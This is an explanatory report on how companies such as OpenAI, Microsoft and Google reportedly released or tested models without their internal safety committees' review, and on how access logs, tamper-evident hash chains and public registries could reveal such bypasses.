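# Disclosure and reporting rules that reveal when an AI safety veto has been bypassed

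## How safety vetoes have been bypassed, and how it came to light

A safety veto is the power of a committee inside or above an AI developer to block the training, release or use of a model. This safety committee may be a committee of the board of directors or a joint review board of staff. Either way, someone other than the people who want to launch the model can block it.

A committee can only refuse models that come before it, so a company can avoid a refusal by avoiding the review. It can let a business partner run the model first, or tell the people who would have called for the review that this model doesn't need one. A bypass is the release or use of a model without the review that the veto depends on, when nobody has formally overruled the committee. It counts as a bypass even if a team simply forgets the review.

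Bypasses are hard to see because the safety committee keeps all its formal powers. None of its decisions has been overruled, and its members often don't know that a question arose. Five kinds of rule could reveal a bypass afterwards: logs of every use of a model by people outside the developer, public registries of releases, legally required reports, whistleblower channels, and audit rights. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that relate to at least some of these. How much these rules can help depends on how bypasses happen in practice. Most of the documented ones involve OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest backer.

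### The Deployment Safety Board

The committee in most of these cases is the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was responsible for reviewing models before release. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a statement of the company's safety policies for the British government, traces the board's processes back to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a product. The review was partly meant to discover what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had already put several of the most advanced models, including GPT-4, through the process.

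Microsoft had a conflict of interest because it helped to run the review and was also the customer that wanted the models for its own products. It invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. Once Microsoft had a working copy of a model, little except its own willingness to wait kept it from releasing that copy to the public.

OpenAI's board of directors is separate from its Deployment Safety Board, though some news reports confusingly call both "the board." The directors oversaw the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but they largely relied on what he and the staff chose to tell them about the Deployment Safety Board's decisions. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, according to Piedmont Exedra's summary.

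OpenAI's oversight bodies now have other names, including the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just fired, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to these three bodies because the bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". A body with that responsibility may still lack the power to veto a launch.

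The evidence about the OpenAI cases varies a good deal in strength. Some of it is sworn testimony. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the company and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April 2026, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* recounts, and several former insiders testified. They risked a perjury charge if they lied, though Musk's lawyers had an obvious interest in which stories the jury heard. Other evidence is journalism based on insiders' accounts, above all a 2025 book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey and an April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by former OpenAI staff, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged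 deceptions and manipulations", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). People who write such memos have usually fallen out with somebody, so their claims should be checked against a second source but not ignored.

### GPT-4 on Bing in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing search users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian press summary of the New Yorker investigation, says that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the Deployment Safety Board's clearance.

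The test needed clearance if the trigger that Microsoft described in 2023 already applied in 2022, because a search engine that answers live users is a downstream deployment on any natural reading of the term. When the story broke, Microsoft's spokesman denied that the model was GPT-4. He did not argue that a small trial is not a release, though one could, and companies often make that distinction.

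Signs of the test were public from the start, but hardly anyone noticed them. In February 2023 the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose published an exchange in which Bing's new chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Reporters then looked for earlier sightings. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had met the chatbot months before, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the public testing to November 2022, when the chatbot was already misbehaving in similar ways. Noticing this would not have been enough, because users in India could see that the chatbot was rude but not which model it ran on.

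The Deployment Safety Board seems to have learned of the test from a series of reports of Bing acting strangely toward users. This account comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024. He gave it to the New York Times, and NZ Herald republished it in June 2024. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board, after finding out, did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely. He presented this as second-hand, but it is the only account that explains how the board found out.

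According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, an employee told one of OpenAI's directors about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Madhyamam names the director as McCauley. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), which draws on Hagey's book, also reports that the independent directors learned of the test informally, and lists it among the things that hardened them against Altman.

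Whether Altman hid the test is less clear than the retellings suggest. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, so someone at the company knew of the plan beforehand, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. If both reports are right, the knowledge stopped below the chief executive, at least for a while, and he may have said nothing in the meeting because he did not know. Either way, the directors learned of the test from a colleague's chance remark rather than from Altman, whose job it was to inform them.

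Microsoft's public account of the India tests changed over time. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That left open whether GPT-4 was added later in the program or never used. In June 2024 Frank Shaw, speaking for Microsoft in a report carried by NZ Herald, said that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it (the newspaper's paraphrase). Microsoft then reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

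Madhyamam places the reversal after the New Yorker investigation of April 2026. Microsoft may have corrected itself sooner, since that date comes from a short summary of a very long article. The reference to a predecessor board is also odd, because Microsoft had told the British government that the joint board's processes went back to 2021. Perhaps the processes came first and the board took its present name later, but in that case some version of the review existed in 2022 and the India test bypassed it.

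Microsoft's denial was effective while it stood. In June 2024, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, warned that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed. It noted that Kokotajlo had made one specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. That was a fair reading of what outsiders could know at the time, since they had only Kokotajlo's hearsay and a corporate spokesman's denial, with no document they could ask to see.

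Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, repeated the allegation under oath in May 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI that can do anything a human can.) She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports the testimony without saying how Campbell knew. Microsoft has itself admitted using GPT-4, but the evidence that it lacked the safety board's clearance is Campbell's testimony and the reporting. Counting from November 2022, the allegation took about nineteen months to reach a newspaper and three and a half years to be repeated by a witness in court. OpenAI's directors knew about the deployment before they dismissed Altman in November 2023,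 but neither Windows Central nor Business Today dates the conversation in which they learned of it.

NZ Herald reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's standard exit agreement, under which departing staff would lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. He said his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back such shares and would drop the clause.

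### Three GPT-4 features and one approval

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors were considering three changes to GPT-4 that people inside the company regarded as somewhat controversial. Sam Altman told them that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved all three. Helen Toner, a researcher on the board, asked for the documents and learned that the committee had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes this account from Hagey's book.

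The committee met and gave a decision, and no one ran a model without its knowledge, but the directors received an inaccurate report of that decision. The claim was hard to catch by instinct because one-third of it was true, and a director who half-remembers an approval has no reason to doubt a chief executive who says it came through. Checking the claim was easy once somebody thought of it, because an approval is a document and Toner could ask to see it.

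*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* doesn't say whether OpenAI shipped the two unapproved changes. If it did, this was a bypass. Otherwise it was an attempted bypass or an honest mistake about which items had been approved, which an executive handling three similar proposals could make. Business Today goes further and says that OpenAI released GPT-4 itself without full board approval. By "board" it appears to mean the directors, so the claim is compatible with Microsoft's statement that the joint process had reviewed GPT-4.

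Toner has said that the episode fitted a pattern. In a May 2024 interview, Toner said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Toner also testified at the Musk trial that the board often learned of big developments at OpenAI through Twitter, not from Altman. If directors cannot count on hearing about a product launch, they can hardly count on hearing which of three features a staff committee turned down. Toner's discovery came at most a year or so after Altman's statement, since the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. The public did not find out until the spring of 2025, when extracts from Hagey's book appeared.

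### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The GPT-4 Turbo case and the India test are separate events, though both concern a GPT-4 model and the same review board. In India, Microsoft ran the original GPT-4 in 2022 without clearance. The question in 2023 was whether OpenAI's chief executive had told a colleague something false so that GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, could avoid the review.

In a video deposition that Elon Musk's lawyers played to the jury in May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…*). She had gone to the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon, and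 found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*). The fact-checking site Lenz quotes the same exchange from Reuters. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

The Wall Street Journal had described the claim in 2025, before Murati's testimony, citing screenshots said to come from her Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Windows Central summarized the response by saying that OpenAI's lead counsel had "refuted the allegations". Given Murati's testimony, this almost certainly means that the lawyer contradicted what Altman had said about the legal department, though it could also be read as saying that the lawyer defended Altman.

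This is a neater way around a veto than the India route. Somebody has to decide whether the committee's rules require it to review each new model. "Legal says we don't need it" moves that decision from the committee to a department that isn't responsible for safety. Most people would accept the answer, because checking it means implying to a lawyer that the chief executive may have made something up. If Murati is right, the legal department had not even given that opinion. She caught the discrepancy by asking Kwon one question, which would have been harder for anybody with less access to him.

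Whether GPT-4 Turbo had a safety review before its release is in dispute. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman released it without one and falsely told others that none was necessary. Murati's reported testimony supports the claim about the false statement but does not establish whether the Deployment Safety Board then reviewed the model, which it may well have done once Murati and Kwon had compared accounts. An expert witness, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, was asked by Molo to assume that Molo's account was true. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer's role was to give an opinion on those facts if Molo proved them.

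Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, argued that a nonprofit's board cannot accept skipped safety reviews even if the model later proves safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. Millions of people used these models without catastrophe, but skipping reviews is still a practical problem, whatever a nonprofit's duties, because nobody knows before the review which model will be unsafe. If a committee sees only the models an executive thinks it needs to see, it is relying on the judgment it exists to check.

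Altman rejected the attacks on his character. When Musk's lawyers cross-examined him about the testimony of Murati, Toner and others, he replied that he believed himself to be "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Axios reported. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) also covers the exchange. His reply did not explain what the legal department had said about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's account also warrants caution, because the jury heard it through a recording that one side's lawyers had chosen, in a lawsuit brought by a business rival.

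Murati probably made her discovery soon after Altman's statement, since she only had to ask Kwon. Newspapers reported it well over a year after her discovery, and it appeared in sworn testimony after about two and a half years. In the meantime, Murati, Toner and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had begun to keep a record of Altman's conduct, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and the directors later acted partly on the basis of that record.

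### Bard and WizardLM-2

The evidence is weakest in Google's case. When the company launched its chatbot Bard in 2023, press reports said that others had changed the risk assessment written by its internal reviewers before the launch. This remains an allegation in the press, without evidence comparable to the testimony in the Musk trial. There is stronger evidence of pressure around the launch. A New York Times report carried by Communications Today, based on accounts from 15 current and former employees and on internal documents, found that Google and Microsoft had become more willing to take risks with their own ethical guidelines after ChatGPT's success.

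If the allegation is right, the method differs from any in the OpenAI cases. Reviewers finish their work, but the people who decide read a milder version of what they wrote. A later check would find both a review and an approval on file. Only a reviewer, or someone who still had the original text, could tell that anything was wrong.

Microsoft's release of WizardLM-2 was an unintentional bypass. In April 2024 a Beijing-based group at Microsoft Research Asia published the model as open source, so anybody could download and run it, and took it down hours later. In a public post, which Slashdot quoted from a press report, the researchers wrote that they had "accidentally missed" the safety testing that Microsoft requires before publication. An employee familiar with the process told the reporter that the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication and tested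 whether it would produce harmful output, such as violent or disturbing content. That description makes the board sound like an internal Microsoft committee, although in 2023 the company had called it a joint body with OpenAI. WizardLM-2 was Microsoft's own release, so the board's remit, or at least its name, evidently extended beyond the partnership.

There is no sign that the team was trying to evade review. It announced the model publicly under its own name and admitted the missing test within the day. The bypass was discovered within hours, while the others in this history took months or years to emerge. Publication helped a good deal, because everyone at Microsoft could see that the model was out, including whoever knew that no test result existed. However, withdrawing the model did not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

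More recent disputes have tended to be about what companies promise the public. In November 2026, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

### The four steps of detection

A bypass comes to light only if four things happen in order:

1. Somebody records the event, whether it is a release, a test with outside users or a statement that no review is necessary.
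2. The record reaches a person outside the bypass, which means somebody who took no part in it and does not depend on those who did.
3. That person compares the record with the approvals the safety committee has actually given.
4. Somebody with the power to act on a mismatch does so.

Each step can fail on its own, and each one did at some point in these cases. The report later considers whether any existing rule would have prevented the failures.

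In the India case, plenty of evidence showed that a chatbot was talking to Indian users in November 2022, but nobody outside Microsoft had a record tying it to GPT-4, and Microsoft later denied that it was GPT-4. A record that omits the model version is of little use, because approvals apply to specific versions. The GPT-4 Turbo case was better documented. If the screenshots from Murati's Slack are genuine, Altman had put the claim about the legal department in writing, so Murati could compare his words with Kwon's.

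The record reached outsiders mostly by luck. McCauley learned of the India test because an employee happened to speak up after a meeting. Kokotajlo had to leave the company and put his shares at risk before he could tell a newspaper. Murati does not fit the second step well, because she reported to Altman and so depended on the person whose statement she was checking. She checked it anyway, but Toner said in a deposition that Murati had hesitated, waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind", according to Big Technology. It would be unwise to build a system that relies on the next chief technology officer to check such statements.

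The comparison was easy for people with inside access. Toner needed the approval documents for three features, and Murati needed a conversation with one lawyer. Outsiders lacked the records to make it. A journalist who wanted to test Kokotajlo's claim in June 2024 would have needed a list of the models Microsoft had run on the public and a list of those the Deployment Safety Board had cleared, and could get neither. Even with both records, the comparison misses cases where someone softens the assessment before sign-off, as was alleged with Bard. The release then matches the approval, and the discrepancy is between two versions of the assessment.

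In the OpenAI cases, the step handled worst was acting on the discovery. The directors voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November 2023, over a much wider set of grievances than skipped reviews, and were reluctant to say why. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, the directors gave way within days, and by the spring of 2025 all but one of those who had voted for the dismissal had left the company, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. None of that directly addressed the India test. By Kokotajlo's account, the Deployment Safety Board knew that Microsoft had gone around it and let the wider rollout proceed. Jacob Hilton, who was a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored", as quoted by Madhyamam.

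## Logs of every outside access to a model

An access log lists who outside the developer got which model version, when, and under what approval. It would supply the record that outsiders lacked in the India case. Outside access means any use of a model by people or companies other than its developer, so the log should include both a partner's small trial and a paying customer's subscription.

### What an entry contains

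Most of the fields are obvious: the recipient, the purpose, the number of users, the start and end dates, and the approval's reference number. The number of users is easy to leave out, but it matters. A committee might approve a test with forty hired testers and refuse one with twenty thousand members of the public, and both could be logged as "partner evaluation".

The model version is harder to record, because companies often keep a name and change the model behind it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the identifier "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the underlying model several times. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives this example in a survey of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine used dated or numbered identifiers, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. None of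 the nine published enough for an outsider to check that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents.

Identifying a model by a hash of its weights avoids the trouble with names. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up a trained model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the approval and the log entry both include the hash, there is no doubt about which model the committee approved.

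Partners often quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. This changes the model's fingerprint, or hash, even if the model behaves almost as before. The log then has to list the quantized copy as a new version derived from the original, and the committee has to decide whether its approval of the original covers the copy.

The fingerprint check's laxness is the bigger problem. Abraham and Bucknall note that governance rules mostly apply to the weights, while many changes happen around them, in the standing instructions to the model, the filters that block harmful output, and the system that routes requests. If a partner switched off the output filter, its model would still match the fingerprint exactly, even though the committee never approved running it that way. Each log entry therefore needs to record the safeguards too. *Audit Trails for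 Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends recording the prompts, settings and safety filters that shape a deployed model's behavior, without trying to keep every low-level setting.

### Comparing the log with the approvals

Reconciliation means comparing what a company released or opened to outsiders with what its committee approved, and explaining every mismatch. Accountants do the same with a ledger and a bank statement.

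A fictional developer's safety committee has issued two approvals for a model whose fingerprint begins 7c1e. Approval A-11, dated 1 March, allows a testing contractor to use the model with up to 50 testers until the end of April. Approval A-12, dated 8 May, allows public release in the developer's own chatbot. The access log follows.

| Entry | Model | Recipient | Purpose | Users | Dates | Approval |
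|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e… | Testing contractor | Safety tests | 40 | 3–28 March | A-11 |
| 2 | 7c1e… | Partner with a search engine | Trial in live search results | 20,000 | 15 April–2 May | none |
| 3 | 7c1e… | General public | Chatbot release | 2,000,000 | from 12 May | A-12 |

The person doing the reconciliation works through it like this:

1. Look up the approval that each entry cites. Entry 2 cites none, so it is a mismatch already.
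2. For the other entries, check that the fingerprint in the log is the one in the approval. Both are 7c1e.
3. Check the scope. Entry 1 has the right recipient and purpose, and 40 testers is within the limit of 50. Entry 3 is the release that A-12 describes.
4. Check that each approval came before the access it covers, and that the access ended when it should have. Both entries pass.
5. Go through the approvals and look for any that no entry cites. There are none here. An unused approval usually means that somebody canceled a launch, but it can also mean that somebody ran the model without logging it.
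6. Ask whoever arranged the trial in entry 2 for a written explanation, and send it to the committee.

The explanation may be innocent. The committee may have approved the trial and the partner forgot the reference number, or the committee may have waived the review for a stated reason, in which case the waiver should be on file. If the partner had written "A-11" in the last column to hide the problem, entry 2 would have passed the first two checks but failed the third, because A-11 covers a different recipient and at most 50 people. If the explanation is that the legal department saw no need for a review, as Murati says Altman told her about GPT-4 Turbo, the committee could ask for the legal department's opinion in writing.

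Software can do the first five steps. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a rule that, in high-risk settings, the log must contain a valid approval before any deployment. The sixth step needs a person, preferably someone who doesn't answer to the team that arranged the trial.

The frequency of reconciliation also matters. A reconciliation at the end of April would have caught the trial while it was still running. One at the end of June would have come about eight weeks after the trial ended, and after the committee had approved the public release without knowing that 20,000 people had already used the model. The committee should have had evidence of any problems in the trial before it decided.

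### Who has to keep the log

A developer can log whatever runs on its own servers. Most customers use a model through an API, which sends requests from their software to the developer's servers, so the developer sees every request. But a partner with its own copy of the weights can run the model on its own machines, out of the developer's view, so only Microsoft could have logged its test in India.

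Cloud companies that host other developers' models are in a similar position. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven such hosts separately, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. Six met three of the four criteria. The main gap was in disclosing changes to the models, such as compression or updates from the original developer. Someone matching fingerprints needs to know about these changes.

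A partner with a copy of the weights needs a duty to keep its own log and a duty to report from it. Both would naturally go in the contract under which it receives the weights. The contract should require the partner to send log entries to the safety committee as well as to the commercial team that manages the partnership, because that team has little reason to look for problems. But only the parties can enforce a contract, and a developer that depends on its partner for money and computing power may prefer not to. A legal duty would not depend on the developer's willingness to act.

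Partners will not want to hand over their full records. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each company keep its own log and share signed pointers to it. A pointer identifies one entry and carries a few non-sensitive fields, such as the model version and the hashes of the files. The partner adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check, so it cannot later deny having made the entry. If an investigator asks for the entry, the partner has to produce one that matches the pointer.

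The duty also has to cover the partner's suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through a vendor's environment. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the users got in on the day Anthropic announced a limited release, and a press report made the matter public. A log that recorded only the vendor's name would not have shown the unauthorized access.

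### Making the log hard to alter

Anyone who runs an unapproved test has a motive to alter the log afterwards. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of AI use, calls ordinary server logs "self-certifying" because the organization that writes the log also controls the system that could change it.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The software stores each entry with a hash calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. In Ojewale and colleagues' prototype, a checking program recalculates the hashes from the start and reports the first one that doesn't match. If somebody changes the 20,000 users in entry 2 to 20, the recalculated hash of entry 2 no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 3's hash. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain in the same place.

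However, a person who controls the entire log can change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash, leaving no visible fault. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain. To make such changes detectable, the company can regularly give the latest 32-byte hash to someone else, such as the committee's secretary, a regulator or a timestamping service. If anyone then changes or deletes an entry made up to that point, the log will no longer match that hash.

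Checking a chain still requires the whole log, which is awkward if the checker is an outsider who should see only one entry. A Merkle tree gets around this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification for a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency, define it in two rules:

- The hash of a single entry *d* is HASH(0x00 || *d*).
- The hash of two neighboring branches is HASH(0x01 || left || right).

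The sign || means "followed by". The leading 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a branch as an entry. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, which is the root.

Suppose the log has eight entries and the company wants to prove to a regulator that entry 3 is among them. It hands over entry 3 and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The regulator hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order. If the outcome equals the root that the company deposited earlier, entry 3 was in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and the regulator never sees the other seven entries.

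A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes because 2³ = 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) needs 20 hashes, which total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that nobody has changed the earlier entries since the company deposited an older root. Suppose the log had four entries when the company deposited a root and now has eight. The company hands over the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, and the regulator combines it with the old root, which should produce the new root. If anybody had altered one of the first four entries, the result would not match. Other log sizes can take a few more hashes, but Laurie and colleagues put the limit at the logarithm (base 2) of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

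These proofs only help if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume an untrusted logger and auditors who keep challenging it to prove that old entries are still there and that the log matches what they saw before. Even then, a dishonest company can show one log to the committee and another to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues concede that their checks can't stop this by themselves. When an access log has only a few readers, the committee and the regulator can easily catch this by comparing the roots they have received.

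These checks cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the search partner never logs its trial, the chain is still intact, every proof checks out and everybody agrees on the root, because the mathematics guarantees only that the list has not changed, not that it was complete to begin with. Evidence of a missing entry has to come from somewhere else, such as computing bills, an employee, an auditor who samples the partner's records, or users who notice something odd. The alternative is to design the system so that an unlogged model doesn't work, and the web's experience with certificates shows how far that approach can go.

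### How public logs caught Symantec

When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is really the bank's. Any of the many authorities could issue a certificate for any site, by mistake or otherwise, without the site's owner knowing, and a criminal with that certificate could impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs that use Merkle trees, and site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

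On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. (A pre-certificate announces a certificate, and browser makers treat issuing one as equivalent to issuing the certificate itself.) Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google had found the pre-certificate in logs run by two separate operators. Symantec had issued it during an internal test, it was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

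The cause resembles a bypass, though nobody had overruled the reviewers. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* quotes Symantec as saying that some quality assurance staff had access to old tools that let them get test certificates without the usual review.

Symantec first counted 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organizations. Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec audited itself again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. It is fairer to leave out the unregistered domains, which had no owners to impersonate, but even then the first count had found only 23 of 187 certificates, about one in eight. The practice went back to 2009, according to Mozilla,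 and Symantec had to update its "Final Report" numerous times.

The logs caught the Google certificate but missed many others for a long time because in 2015 Google's browser, Chrome, required logging only for Extended Validation certificates, a class with stricter identity checks. Sleevi thought that logging the rest might have exposed the problem sooner, and Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. An access log that covered launches but not "tests" would have missed the India test in the same way. Several browser makers eventually agreed to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates altogether.

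Google could spot the bad entry because it knew what it had requested, and a safety committee likewise knows what it has approved. The enforcement is harder to copy. Certificate Transparency is meant to lead browsers to refuse unlogged certificates, which would make those certificates useless, but a model's weights work just as well without being logged. Anyone who visits a site can also see its certificate, and outsiders can add the certificates they find to the logs, whereas a person chatting with an unapproved model cannot see its fingerprint.

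### Logging and access lists in 2026

Several research groups are working on the technology. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues comes closest to what a safety committee needs, because it records approvals and waivers in the same log as deployments. *Right to History* (2026) applies the trees used in Certificate Transparency to the actions of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes durable receipts for individual policy decisions, but reports that its system has no public service or outside witnesses to compare copies of the log.

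Other proposals rely on hardware. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes that a protected part of the machine sign a certificate for every answer a model gives, recording the time, the hash of the weights and the level of compression. An outside checker would verify the signature against the chip maker's published certificate and look up the weights' hash in the model vendor's published list. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a similar scheme with a signed, tamper-evident record of changes to filters and settings, which would cover the case of the missing output filter. Such certificates would let an honest partner prove which model it had run, but a partner could still hide a test by running it on a machine without the special hardware.

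The closest real example of an outside party holding a list of who can access a model comes from the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners. Accounts differ on whether the government only received the list of partners, which is a form of disclosure, or approved each name on it, which is a veto. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 companies and that the government had approved them. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".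 Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) also reports that OpenAI said customers needed government clearance first.

Either way, an outside body knew which companies were supposed to have the model, but it may not have been able to tell whether anyone else did. The published accounts mention companies but not fingerprints or numbers of users. The partners reached the models through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack, a technology news site, so Amazon presumably held some of the records of actual use. The government was also worried about the model's hacking abilities, which is a different question from whether OpenAI's own safety bodies had approved each partner.

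Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration lifted the restrictions after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). OpenAI had objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them. That objection is reasonable for approvals but much weaker against a duty to list recipients, which needn't delay anyone's access.

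No law appears to require a log of every outside access to a model. The closest provision is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. Ojewale and colleagues summarize it as requiring providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging so that regulators can check whether a system worked as intended. Those duties have yet to take effect, and "high-risk" refers mainly to sensitive uses such as hiring, regardless of how powerful the model is. A company could log everything Article 12 requires and still have no list of the partners that had tried an unreleased model. The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on published documents and reports to the state. For now, then, a developer keeps an access log only if it chooses to or agrees to in a contract.

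### Objections

Customers may not want anyone to know that they are trying out a model, and some, such as hospitals or defense contractors, have good reasons. But an access log needs only the organization's name, the purpose and the total number of users, not what people typed. Ojewale and colleagues recommend favoring such metadata over raw text and recording who consults the log. Inclusion proofs also help, because a company can show a regulator one customer's entry and keep the rest private. However, someone who suspects that a particular customer took part in a particular trial can write out the likely entry, hash it and see whether it matches. Adding a long random string to each entry before hashing prevents this.

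Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. A list of trials before release reveals much about a company's product plans, and developers and their partners often compete, as OpenAI and Microsoft do in chatbots. Signed pointers hide the details, and a neutral third party could run a shared log. But somebody has to read the purpose and the number of users in plain text, since a hash can't show that 20,000 users exceed a limit of 50. The safety committee is the natural choice because, if the veto is working, it sees the plan before the trial starts and shouldn't learn any new secrets from the log.

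Cost is a weak objection to access logs, though a more reasonable one to logs of everything a model does. Ojewale and colleagues warn that continuous use and monitoring can produce millions of records. An access log has one row for each combination of recipient, version and purpose, and a general release needs only one row. A developer with 300 partners and ten versions a year would add about 3,000 rows a year if every partner tried every version once.

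The main burden is the time people spend investigating mismatches, most of which will be clerical. If there are too many, staff will start dismissing them without investigating. The software could reduce the number by rejecting any entry without a valid approval, but then a partner that had no approval would probably log nothing. It is better to accept the incomplete entry and send it to the committee.

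## Public registries of model releases

A release registry is a public list on which a developer must enter every model version it releases. Anyone who comes across a model can look it up, and if it isn't listed, that is evidence of a possible veto bypass. Only a few people can read access logs, and most of them work for the companies involved, but anyone can check a registry without having contacts inside the company or risking a job.

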